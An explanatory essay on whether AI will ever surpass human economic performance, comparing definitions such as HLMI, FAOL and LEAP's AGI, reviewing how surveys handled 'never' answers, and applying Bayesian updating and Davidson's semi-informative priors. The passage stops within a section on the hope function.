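# Will AI ever surpass human economic performance? The evidence on fundamental barriers

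## What would count as AI surpassing human economic performance?

Artificial intelligence (AI) would surpass human economic performance if machines did all or nearly all economically valuable work better and more cheaply than people. Forecasters mostly ask when this will happen, which is a separate question from whether it ever will. People who doubt that it will happen cite theorems about computation, the messiness of ordinary life, the supply of energy and chips, the difficulty of building a hand as good as a human one, the workings of markets, or the chance that societies will refuse to allow it. Assessing any of these arguments requires a more exact definition of surpassing human performance, because the same machine can pass one reasonable test and fail another.

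### Three tests

Two commonly used tests appear in the questionnaire for AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, part of a series that has polled AI researchers since 2016. One is *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), which exists when unaided machines "can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Under the questionnaire's instructions, respondents should ignore any aspect of a task in which being human is itself the advantage, such as being acceptable as a member of a jury. They should also consider what machines can do, regardless of whether anyone uses them for it.

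The other AI Impacts test, *full automation of labor* (FAOL), concerns jobs. An occupation is fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers, and FAOL is reached when every occupation is fully automatable. The same two instructions apply.

In the most recent round of the survey, researchers put even odds on HLMI by 2042 and on FAOL only by 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), although the two look like nearly the same event. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, or one large and complicated task, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every job. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found a gap of more than sixty years in each of the three earlier rounds and write that they do not know what accounts for it. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we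 analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, treats the two questions as two framings of one event and pools the answers. Pooling is sensible if respondents were only reacting to the wording, but less so if they had different events in mind.

In the essay *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, a former AI Impacts employee leans towards the view that respondents think of HLMI and FAOL as different events. Respondents may take "task" to mean something narrow and well specified, and "occupation" to include broad, unwritten responsibilities. Or they may take "task" to mean only mental work, and "occupation" to mean both mental and physical work. The examples may matter too, since some people saw a list of specific tasks before the HLMI question, and the FAOL question followed questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers.

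The third test comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which gives results from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI experts, economists and people with strong forecasting records. LEAP includes questions about *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which usually means AI with broadly human-level ability. LEAP defines it as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile 2025 professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each primarily non-physical occupation. The system may cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor.

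| | HLMI | FAOL | LEAP's AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Every task | Every occupation | At least 90% of useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation |
| Physical work | Included | Included | Left out |
| Quality | Better than human workers | Better than human workers | Better than the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 |
| Price | Below human cost | Below human cost | Up to five times human cost |
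| What must exist | Machines able to do the work | Machines that "could be built" | A product on sale |
| Tasks where being human is the advantage | Set aside | Set aside | No exclusion, though the spare 10% may absorb some of them |

LEAP's test is easier than the AI Impacts one on scope and price but harder on quality. It compares AI with a very good professional, while the AI Impacts wording doesn't specify whether the comparison is with an average worker or the best one. The looser price requirement matters most here, because an employer choosing on cost alone would not replace a clerk with software that does slightly better work for five times the money. So AI could meet LEAP's definition of AGI without surpassing people economically in the strict sense.

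Some definitions are looser. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, cites the 2018 charter of the AI company OpenAI, which defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". That requires much less than outperforming humans at all such work, and the definition sets no limit on price.

### A nurse's job under each test

O*NET OnLine, the US government's occupational database, describes registered nurses as people who assess patients, draw up and carry out care plans, give medication and keep records (*Occupation keyword search*). Sumner, Chew and colleagues (2026) timed nurses' work over 48 shifts at a Singapore hospital in *Implications for Virtual Nursing Role Development in Acute Nursing Care*. On an average day shift, a registered nurse spent 117 minutes entering data into medical records and 104 reading them, 134 talking in person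 with other staff, 88 handling medication, 46 talking with patients, 13 bathing them and 12 helping them with the toilet. Excluding breaks, about two-thirds of the recorded time went on work away from the patient. But enrolled nurses, who do more of the bodily care, spent 57 minutes helping patients with the toilet by day and 103 at night.

Suppose a company sells software, with no robot body, that handles nursing records, handovers and care plans and talks with patients through a screen. It does these tasks better than 90% of nurses but costs twice as much as a nurse's time.

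For nursing, this software passes LEAP's test whether or not nursing counts as a "primarily non-physical" occupation, which is debatable. The test excludes nursing if it doesn't count, and otherwise covers only the non-physical part of the job, which the software does within the price limit. The software fails HLMI because it cannot bathe anyone and because it costs more than the nurse even for record-keeping. It also fails FAOL, since no hospital could run a ward on it. Cutting its price to a tenth would fix only the cost problem, so it would still fail both.

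Machines could also meet the HLMI standard but not FAOL, depending on what counts as a task. A separate machine for each activity on the researchers' list, including a robot that bathes patients, might beat a nurse on quality and cost. If "task" means an item on a list, these machines would meet the HLMI standard for nursing. But the registered nurses in the study spent 209 minutes of the day shift doing two or more things at once, and on a real ward someone has to decide whether a call bell should come before the medication round. If the machines could not run the shift, they would fail FAOL. On the broader reading that AI Impacts intended, running the shift is itself a task, so they would also fail HLMI.

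The two definitions may also differ over a machine that has been designed but not built. Engineers might have a proven design for a robot nurse that would do the whole job for less than a human, but nobody may yet be willing to pay for the first one. FAOL is about whether machines "could be built", so the design is arguably enough. The HLMI question concerns when such machines will exist, so on a literal reading a design does not qualify.

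A machine that cannot do nursing falls short of HLMI and FAOL, but one that can must also do every other kind of work to qualify, including management. A reader commenting on *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* points out that "all tasks" includes managerial, strategic and political decisions, which people tend to forget when they picture automation as a set of tools.

### Is "human level" too vague to forecast?

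Some critics think the comparison between AI and humans is undefined. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) argues that "human-level intelligence" does not refer to a definite property. People differ enormously in ability, schooling and access to tools, and there is no agreed list of tasks, or budget of time and resources, for comparing them with a machine. People are also not general problem-solvers. They do badly at large-scale arithmetic, which is trivial for a computer, and do well at much else because they grew up in surroundings that taught it to them. Majumdar concludes that "human-level" is a sociological comparison and cannot serve as a definition.

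This seems right about the phrase, but it weakens the three tests much less. Majumdar proposes that anyone who makes a claim about AGI should state the set of tasks, how often each comes up, the measure of performance, and the resources allowed. An economic test supplies much of this, so a hospital manager can compare a robot with a nurse without a theory of general intelligence. The tasks are the ones people get paid for, the measure is how well human workers do them, and the budget is what those workers cost.

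LEAP's 90% threshold is still vague, because it could mean 90% of the items on a list of tasks, of the hours worked, or of the wages paid. In the nursing study, a machine that did all of a registered nurse's work away from the patient would cover 42% of the kinds of activity other than breaks (11 of 26), but about 68% of the nurse's daytime working minutes. The Forecasting Research Institute also gives a second wording of its test in a footnote, which compares AI with "top human performance" on "the vast majority" of non-physical work tasks and sets no price limit. LEAP avoids such disputes by asking panelists to forecast whether more than half the panel will agree that AGI exists. This makes the question answerable but ties the answer to the panel's opinion.

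HLMI avoids the counting problem by requiring machines to do every task, but one obscure skill could then delay HLMI for decades after machines had taken over the rest. Under either definition, the vagueness can change the date when AI counts as surpassing humans, but it gives no reason to think that machines will stop improving before they reach that point.

### Why people can still have jobs

Feasibility and adoption are easy to confuse because the most visible sign of automation is somebody losing a job. HLMI and FAOL are demanding tests of feasibility because they include price. Epoch AI's *Challenges in predicting AI automation* argues that most forecasting methods assess how soon AI will be technically able to do a task but neglect costs, incentives, the reorganization of work and society's decisions. Many also fail to distinguish full automation from partial automation.

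If a robot could do a nurse's whole job better and for less money, human nurses might still keep working for years. The law may require a licensed human, the hospital may not have reorganized its routines around the robot, and patients may want a person. People might also stay in work because of comparative advantage, the principle that it can make economic sense to give a job to whoever gives up least by doing it, even when another party does it better. In all these cases, the robot would still meet the nursing part of the HLMI and FAOL definitions. *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* discusses a future in which occupations go unautomated for more than fifty years after they become automatable, as one possible explanation for the gap between the survey dates.

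People disagree about how long such a state could last. The reader quoted above thinks competition would end it quickly, because a firm that automates everyone except its chief executive is then limited by that person, and a rival that automates the chief executive too may drive it out of the market. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects slower change. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote published by AI as Normal Technology, he argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. His claim is about adoption, so he could be right even if HLMI arrived tomorrow.

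Employment figures can also overstate what AI can do. If software took over the paperwork, a ward might need fewer nurses even though the software couldn't do the rest of their job. Better evidence that AI had fallen short of human performance would be a job that employers are free and eager to give to a machine, but that no machine does well enough for less than a human costs.

### Four meanings of "never"

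People give four arguments that AI will never surpass human economic performance, however much time passes. Each argument needs different evidence.

The event might be impossible in principle, meaning that some mathematical or physical fact rules it out no matter how much money or time people spend. For example, a theorem might show that no computation could match a nurse's judgment that a patient is getting worse. This claim differs from "slow", the view that the event will happen but only after many decades.

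AI that surpasses human economic performance might be physically possible but take more research, data or energy than people will ever manage to provide. This case is hard to distinguish from slow progress, because effort beyond the means of one century may be within the means of the next. Someone who says "never" has to believe that the requirement will always exceed the available resources, and showing that the requirement is very large doesn't establish that.

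Machines might be able to do all human work but always cost more than people. In that case HLMI and FAOL would never arrive, though LEAP's AGI still could if machines cost no more than five times as much as people. For machines to remain more expensive forever, their cost would need a floor that stays above the cost of human labor. Without one, even very slow progress would eventually close the gap. A robot that costs ten times as much as a nurse, and becomes 1% cheaper each year relative to her wages, would match her cost after about 229 years.

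The event might also be possible but prevented by law, public refusal or catastrophe. A ban on robots in hospitals would block adoption but not feasibility, so HLMI could still arrive. A ban on the research, or a collapse of the chip industry, could stop the machines from existing. Such a barrier would have to hold everywhere and indefinitely to justify "never", since a ban that lapsed after eighty years would only cause a delay. The HLMI question, unlike the FAOL question, includes an instruction to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", so HLMI forecasts leave out some of the ways the event might be prevented.

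"Not by 2100" is a weaker claim than any of these four kinds of "never", because it is compatible with all of them and also with success in 2101. LEAP asks for the probability of AGI before 2100, so the remaining probability covers both late arrival and no arrival. *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* rounds "by 2116", the even-odds date for FAOL in the 2023 survey, to "maybe never", because forecasts so far ahead deserve little trust. That caution about the data is fair, but the rounding merges two different beliefs, since a researcher who names a year in the next century still expects full automation to happen.

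## How much probability do forecasters give to "never"?

Few surveys on the future of AI have offered "never" as an answer. In those that did, between a few percent and 41% of respondents chose it, depending heavily on the event they were asked about. Most well-known forecasts come from surveys that did not offer the option, or whose analysts lost those answers when they combined the responses into a single curve.

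### Polls that allowed the answer

The 41% comes from AI@50, a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College. The organizers asked participants for the earliest date at which machines would "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that of the 123 people who answered, 50 said never and another 50 said more than fifty years.

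Luke Muehlhauser, whom AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* cites, points out that many of the voters were probably college students, and that some may have taken the question to include machine consciousness. His second point fits the answers to another question asked the same day, when only 15 of 110 people (14%) said that humans would never understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought on a machine. Many of those who ruled out "every aspect" of intelligence may therefore not have been ruling out machine thought, let alone machine labor.

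In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom invited 549 people to take a survey, including conference-goers, members of the Greek AI association and the hundred most-cited authors in the field, and 170 replied. They asked about a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", which is easier than the AI Impacts tests because it covers only most professions and ignores price. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% probability of such a machine, choosing any year up to 5000 or "never". Two people (1.2%) chose "never" for the 10% date, seven (4.1%) for the 50% date and 28 (16.5%) for the 90% date.

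Answering "never" for the 90% date expresses a fairly mild opinion. It means that the person gives the event more than a 10% chance of never happening, and they might still think it 85% likely to happen. Answering "never" for the 50% date means that they think the event more likely than not will never happen, and only seven of 170 people gave that answer.

If everyone answered consistently, these counts mean that two people gave "never" a probability of more than 90%, five gave it between 50% and 90%, 21 gave it between 10% and 50%, and the other 142 gave it 10% or less. The group's average must then lie between about 4% and 18%. That range leaves out catastrophes, because the instructions were to assume that science would continue without major disruption. It also counts any date after 5000 as "never".

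The "never" answers may be noisy. On a separate question about which research approaches might contribute most, 17.8% of respondents chose "No method will ever contribute to this aim", over four times the share who ticked "never" for the 50% date. Some respondents apparently chose that option but also named a year. Müller and Bostrom found no relevant correlation between people's choices on that question and the dates they gave.

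In March 2016 the American Association for AI sent its fellows a one-question survey on behalf of Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI. Fellows had to say when "we will achieve Superintelligence", meaning an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Of the 80 who replied, 25% said never and 67.5% said in more than 25 years, according to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*. A fellow could answer "never" and still expect full automation, because machines could do every paid job better and more cheaply than people without being much smarter than the best human minds. Each fellow chose one of four answers, so the 25% is a share of respondents and doesn't measure how sure any of them were.

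In the most recent poll with a comparable option, the news outlet Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers from 1 to 9 October 2026. It defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human, with no condition on price. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% said AGI already exists. Doubts about current methods were common in this small sample, with 52.4% saying that AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, but only 3.9%, or four people, said that it cannot be achieved.

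| Poll | People who answered | Event | "Never" |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI@50, 2006 | 123 | Machines simulate every aspect of human intelligence | 41% |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | Machines do most professions as well as a typical human | 4.1% for the 50% date, 16.5% for the 90% date |
| Etzioni, 2016 | 80 | Superintelligence | 25% |
| Cybernews, 2026 | 103 | AGI, covering intellectual tasks only | 3.9% |

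The two high figures in the last column are for the two most demanding events, so the column is not good evidence of a decline. Because no group has answered the same "never" question twice, nobody knows how far opinion has moved.

### How "never" drops out of the published dates

Müller and Bostrom reported the "never" answers but left them out of their averages. For the 90% date, which had a published median of 2075, this excluded one in six respondents. Counting "never" as later than every named year would have made the median later and left the mean undefined.

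AI Impacts handled the problem differently in its 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Half of them estimated how many years it would take for the probability of HLMI or FAOL to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Grace and colleagues coded the answer "never" as 100,000,000 years.

We can use that huge number to work out how rare the answer was. In the raw data that Adamczewski tabulates, the mean response for the 90% date of FAOL is about 1.01 million years. One "never" in every hundred responses would by itself raise the mean by a million years, so at most about 1% of the responses can have been "never". For HLMI the maximum is just under 0.5%. These shares are far below the 16.5% in Müller and Bostrom's survey, even though the event is harder to achieve. The format probably explains much of the difference, because Müller and Bostrom offered a "never" box, while AI Impacts had people type their answers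 into a text field. Doubtful respondents could type a large number instead, and 15% of respondents put the 90% date for FAOL at least 500 years away.

Grace and colleagues then fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. They used the gamma distribution, a standard curve for waiting times with two adjustable numbers, a shape k and a time scale θ. Under it, the probability that the event happens within t years is

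F(t) = γ(k, t/θ) / Γ(k),

where Γ(k) is the gamma function and γ(k, t/θ) is the part of it accumulated up to t/θ. As t grows, F(t) always climbs to 1. No choice of k and θ can represent somebody who thinks that the event has a 70% chance of happening and a 30% chance of never happening. That person gets a curve that rises slowly and reaches near-certainty in the remote future. To allow for "never", the curve would need a third number q, the probability that the event doesn't happen at any date. The chance of arrival within t years would then be (1 − q)F(t), which levels off at 1 − q. Without q, the published curves would have reached 100% whatever the researchers believed.

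The fitting also distorted the part of the answers where doubt would show up. A gamma curve can pass through two points exactly but usually not three, and Adamczewski found that the method tended to match two and miss either the 10% or the 90% point. One respondent thought the event 90% likely within 150 years, and the fitted curve made it 99.98% likely. The remaining 10% might have reflected a belief in "never" or in a very late date, but the curve reduced it to 0.02%.

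The survey's headline results were a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of FAOL by 2116, a gap that remains unexplained. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. That would explain the later FAOL date only if many respondents ignored the instruction to disregard adoption.

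Adamczewski's reanalysis pools the two sets of answers. It also fits a curve through all three of each person's points and takes the median of the curves at each date, whereas Grace and colleagues took the mean. It gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. In the original analysis, the 80% date was 2110 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 2843 for full automation of labor (FAOL).

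The 2843 date is so late because of a sizable minority of sceptics. By 2500, most people's fitted curves for FAOL are close to 100%, but the sceptics' curves are still far below that, which holds the mean down for centuries. The median doesn't depend on how far below the middle they are, so they stop affecting the date once more than half the group is confident. The earlier date in the reanalysis is therefore not evidence that there are few sceptics. Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is the better choice, and he recommends showing the spread of opinion next to it. For 2103, the middle half of his respondents' probabilities ranges from 25% to 100%.

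Small changes in wording also moved the dates a great deal. Researchers asked to name a year for a given probability put a 50% chance on HLMI within 17 years, while those asked to give a probability for a fixed year put the same chance on 34 years. If rephrasing the question this way can double the estimate, a difference of a few percentage points between two surveys in the probability of "never" means very little.

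### LEAP's forecast to 2100

The best current figures come from the LEAP survey wave that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree that AGI exists. If this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

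People often quote the 2050 date without its condition, which is that AGI arrives at all. The experts put the chance of that at 80%. If AGI does arrive, they give it a 50% chance of coming by 2050, so the overall chance by then is about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The same calculation gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. Since 50% is halfway between 40% and 60%, linear interpolation puts the experts' unconditional median in 2057 or 2058.

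This calculation is rough because multiplying two medians doesn't generally give the median of the products. The expert who gives the median answer on whether AGI will arrive may not give the median answer on when. The panel's actual median for 2050 could be noticeably above or below 40%.

The remaining 20% is the closest thing in the LEAP results to a probability of "never", but it also covers other outcomes. AGI could arrive in 2110, or a war or a ban could delay it past the end of the century. AI might also pass every part of the test in a laboratory without being put on sale, or go on sale but leave the panel split over whether it had met the 90% threshold. An expert who is certain AGI will come eventually could still give 80%, and so could one who puts the entire remaining 20% on "never". The median is the same either way, so 20% is at most a loose upper limit on the probability the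 middle expert gives to "never".

In 2022 the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 forecasters made predictions and tried to persuade one another over four months. Hadshar (2023) reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that the median superforecaster gave a 75% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2100, and the median expert gave 85%. Another group of superforecasters, working with the forecasting company Good Judgment in the same year, gave a 60% chance of AGI by 2100, according to the forum post *Even after GPT-4, AI researchers forecasted a 50% chance of …*. The remaining probabilities (25%, 15% and 40%) and LEAP's 20% can't be read as a trend, because the questions differ too much.

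The tournament also shows how unstable such numbers are within one group. In a follow-up survey, the organizers asked directly about AI cheap and capable enough to fully replace human labor, or an equally profound transformation. Superforecasters gave it a 13% chance by 2070. Many of the same people had given 21% by 2050 and 75% by 2100 when asked about Bostrom's opinion. They may have thought the labor test was much harder, since it is closer to the economic meaning of human-level AI. But their answers were also inconsistent within the follow-up survey. About 26% of superforecasters gave AGI at least even odds by 2070, while about 38% agreed it would arise by 2072.

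The teams in the tournament had to write down their reasons. For earlier dates, they cited the pace of recent progress, the possibility that AI would keep improving predictably with more computing power and data, and wars that might start an arms race. For later dates, they argued that those improvements might stop and AI would then need new breakthroughs. That argument implies only a delay, unless the breakthroughs can't be made. Someone also suggested that we may be living in a simulation in which building AGI is impossible. That would mean "never", though it is hard to see what evidence could count for or against it.

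### Does LEAP measure probabilities?

Critics have objected to asking LEAP's panelists what the panel will say. In the first wave, in 2025, panelists read slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030, and predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each one as the best match. The Forecasting Research Institute reported the result as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A forecaster who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose "slow" gives the same answer, 30%, as one who is 99% sure. Bouchard compared this with asking what share of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a certain Icelandic volcano has erupted. Nearly all of them will agree on whether it has, so a person who thinks an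 eruption is 51% likely should answer about 100%.

Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, defended the method, saying that asking about the panel's later judgment lets the institute reward accurate answers to questions that have no official outcome, and that other researchers have used similar techniques. But by early December 2025 the institute had reworded its report to state that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say that rapid progress is the closest match.

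The objection is much weaker against the AGI forecast. For that forecast, the institute asked for the probability of a definite event, that a majority of the panel would agree, so the 80% is a probability. But it is the probability of a vote's outcome, and most of the people voting in 2090 have not yet joined the panel.

Bouchard's first complaint is more relevant to "never". Even the slow scenario had AI doing half of all day-long freelance programming jobs by 2030, and there was no option for AI that hardly improved. Murphy replied that panelists could pick "slow" as the best match for anything slower. That is true, but it means the results can't show how many of them expected stagnation. On the AGI question, panelists can at least express doubt by giving a low probability, such as 5%.

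### How good have AI forecasts been?

The field began with a famously over-optimistic forecast. Obsolete's *In Defense of "Artificial Intelligence"* recounts that the organizers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference told their prospective funder to expect "a significant advance" in areas such as machine language use and creativity from ten men working for two months. Sixty years later, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton predicted that radiologists would stop reading scans within about five years. He was wrong mostly about the job and the demand for it, and only partly about the software. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) quotes him explaining that cheaper readings led hospitals to do more scans, and that he had modeled the whole profession on a former student who only interpreted scans.

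Surveys did better than these individuals. In 2016 AI Impacts asked 352 researchers to forecast 32 milestones. Six or seven years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged their forecasts, taken together, "just right". Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for 2025 was nearly exact on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems (40% predicted, 40.7% achieved), but 20 percentage points too low on the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench.

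Since then most forecasters have underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored eighteen months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, which was more than most people expected, and it reached 94% by September. In December 2024 the median AI researcher thought that AI would take until about 2054 to solve a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with a million-dollar reward each. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem.

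LEAP's own panel had a similar experience. Its experts expected that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. Before the wave closed in May, METR had measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

There are exceptions. The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* described AI overtaking human cognitive performance around 2027. In February 2026, the project calculated that progress was running at about two-thirds of the pace it had expected, and it moved its dates to between 2029 and 2032, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). Todd cites a later estimate of 70–90% of that pace and counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts. He also notes that most forecasters, including himself, correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now.

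Overconfidence seems to be common on all sides. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini (2025) describes asking readers for ranges they were 90% sure would contain the answer. On a question about competitive programming, the ranges were so narrow that at least half would miss the answer, whatever it was. A forecaster who gives "never" a probability of 0% or 100% claims even more certainty, about a much longer period.

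Todd's results are good evidence that many people's forecast dates are too late, at least for software, but this scoring provides little evidence about whether "never" is right. A forecaster who gives "never" 30% and one who gives it 0% can make identical predictions for every benchmark in 2026, and get identical scores, if they disagree only about what happens after the scoring stops.

The benchmarks are also an unusual sample of work. Mathematics and programming have answers that a computer can check, and neither requires a body. HLMI and FAOL depend on the last task or occupation that machines master, which could be one that nobody has thought to measure. Fast progress on FrontierMath is evidence against saying "never" on the grounds that machines can't produce new mathematics, but it is much weaker evidence against saying "never" because no robot will ever be able to bathe a patient for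 less than a nurse costs.

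## How should a forecaster divide belief between "never" and "slow"?

Evidence should shift a forecaster's belief between "never" and "slow" only if it is more probable under one than under the other. Machines have not yet surpassed human economic performance, which is certain under "never" and almost as probable under "slow," so this record favors "never" only slightly. How much it does so depends on how surprising the record would be if machines can eventually surpass humans.

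### The updating rule

Suppose a forecaster gives "never" a probability q before she looks at the record. This is her prior. The remaining 1 − q goes to the event happening at some date. Let S be the probability that, if the event does happen eventually, it would still not have happened by today. If the event never happens, it is certain not to have happened by today. So there are two ways to arrive at the present without success, one with probability q and the other with probability (1 − q)S. Her posterior, the probability of "never" once she has taken the failure so far into account, is the first as a share of the total:

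P(never | no success yet) = q / (q + (1 − q)S).

This is Bayes' theorem applied to two hypotheses. It is easier to use with odds, the ratio of the probability of "never" to the probability of "eventually". Failure multiplies those odds by 1/S, so they barely change if S is close to 1 and double if S is 1/2. A forecaster who starts with q at exactly 0 or 1 stays there whatever happens, which is a good reason to avoid both.

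Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, uses the example of a red button to show why the revision is necessary. Alex thinks it equally likely that the button can never make a sound and that each press has a 50% chance of making one. After one silent press, the rule raises the probability of "never" from 1/2 to 2/3, and after three to 8/9. If Alex instead kept his beliefs fixed at 50/50, he would contradict himself. He would give each press a 75% chance of silence, and so three silent presses in a row a 42% chance, but three silent presses can't be less likely than permanent silence, to which he gives a 50% chance.

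### Years as trials

The hard part is estimating S. Davidson tries to do this for AGI, which he defines as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than the human would cost. This is close to the HLMI test but leaves out physical work. He treats each year since the 1956 Dartmouth conference as a trial with the same unknown chance of success.

The traditional way to estimate an unknown chance is Laplace's rule of succession. Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen on each of N days. He assumed that, before any observations, every chance between 0 and 1 was equally plausible. Under that assumption, the probability of a different result after N identical ones is 1/(N + 2). By the end of 2020 there had been 64 years without AGI, so the rule gives a probability of 1/66 for AGI in 2021 and,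 applied year by year, 20% for AGI by the end of 2036.

To find S, we multiply the chances of failure in each of the 64 years:

S = 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × 64/65 = 1/65.

On these assumptions, if AGI is possible, a run of failures this long had only a 1.5% chance. Now suppose that a forecaster in 1956 gave a 20% probability to AGI being impossible, which is the figure Davidson tests. Her posterior is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8/65), or 94%. (Davidson once gave 92% for this case, which doesn't follow from these inputs, though a prior of 15% would produce it.)

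This apparently strong argument for "never" rests on a silly starting point. Laplace's rule implies that AGI had a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years. *Holes in Bayesian statistics* (Gelman and Yao, 2020) counts terrible inferences from flat or weak priors among the method's main defects, and this is a good example. A prior that treats every chance of success as equally likely is wildly optimistic about a hard research problem, even though it looks like the most modest choice.

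Davidson's remedy is to choose the *first-trial probability*, the chance of success in the first year, instead of accepting Laplace's 1/2. If it is 1/m, the chance of success after N failed years becomes 1/(N + m). Most of the terms cancel when we multiply the yearly chances of failure, which leaves

S = (m − 1) / (m − 1 + N).

With a first-trial probability of 1/100, S after 64 years is 99/163, or about 61%. The same 20% prior then rises only to 29%.

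| First-trial probability | S after 64 failed years | "Impossible", starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1.5% | 94% |
| 1/10 | 12% | 67% |
| 1/20 | 23% | 52% |
| 1/100 | 61% | 29% |
| 1/300 | 82% | 23% |
| 1/1000 | 94% | 21% |

Failure so far favours "never" only to the extent that the forecaster expected early success. It should greatly change the beliefs of somebody who shared the Dartmouth organizers' hopes for a single summer's work, but barely affect somebody who thought in 1956 that AGI would take several centuries. As a result, a more optimistic starting assumption can lead to a lower chance of AGI in Davidson's figures. With 20% initially on "impossible", a first-trial probability of 1/10 gives a 5.9% chance of AGI by 2036, while 1/100 gives 6.3%, because the more optimistic forecaster has moved more of her belief to "impossible".

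### Choosing the inputs

Davidson chooses the first-trial probability mainly by comparing AGI with past developments, as he explains in the shorter *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*. Scientific fields have often reached very ambitious goals within a few decades. For example, physicists didn't know about the strong nuclear force in 1930 but had built an atom bomb by 1945. He therefore gives AGI at least a 5% chance in its first fifty years, which requires a first-trial probability of about 1/1000 or more. But he counts only two technological changes in history that transformed work and society as AGI would, the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions. Allowing for the faster pace of modern technology, he takes this to imply a first-trial probability of no more than about 1/100. He settles on 1/300, which means even odds of success within about three centuries of starting.

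He admits that these judgments are highly subjective, and his list of successes is selective because fields that failed get less attention. But the judgments affect the probability of "never" only modestly, raising it from 20% to between 21% and 29% across his preferred range.

Another input, the number of *virtual successes*, sets how firmly the forecaster holds her first guess. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives the example of a forecaster who starts with a yearly chance of 1/100 and then sees a hundred failures. With one virtual success, her estimate drops to 1/200, but with ten it drops only to 1/110. Davidson prefers values between 0.5 and 1. With a first-trial probability of 1/100 and a 20% prior on "impossible", the posterior on "impossible" is 27% for half a virtual success and 32% for ten, so this choice hardly matters here.

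The starting date matters somewhat more. Davidson also considers beginning the count in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable. If earlier attempts had no real chance, their failure isn't evidence either way. Counting from 2000 leaves only 20 failed years by 2020, and with a first-trial probability of 1/100, the posterior is 23% instead of 29%.

Davidson's central forecast started with a 10% probability that AGI is impossible and arrived at a 20% chance of AGI by 2100. The LEAP experts gave 80% to their version of AGI by the same date. The two forecasts use different tests for AGI and different evidence, since Davidson deliberately left out everything about what AI systems can do. He imagined a forecaster who had been isolated since 1956 and received yearly news only of the inputs to research and whether AGI had arrived. Extending the count to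 the end of 2026 raises the 29% to 30%, but this update ignores everything else that has happened in AI since 2020. The method is a reasonable starting point, but it leaves out too much evidence to be used alone.

### The hope function

People who search without success often feel both that the object probably isn't there and that they must be about to find it, and both feelings can be right. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) describes looking for a letter in a desk with eight drawers. There is an 80% chance that the letter is in the desk, and if it is, it is equally likely to be in any drawer.

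| Empty drawers so far | Letter is in the desk | Letter is in the next drawer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% |
| 1 | 78% | 11% |
| 4 | 67% | 17% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% |

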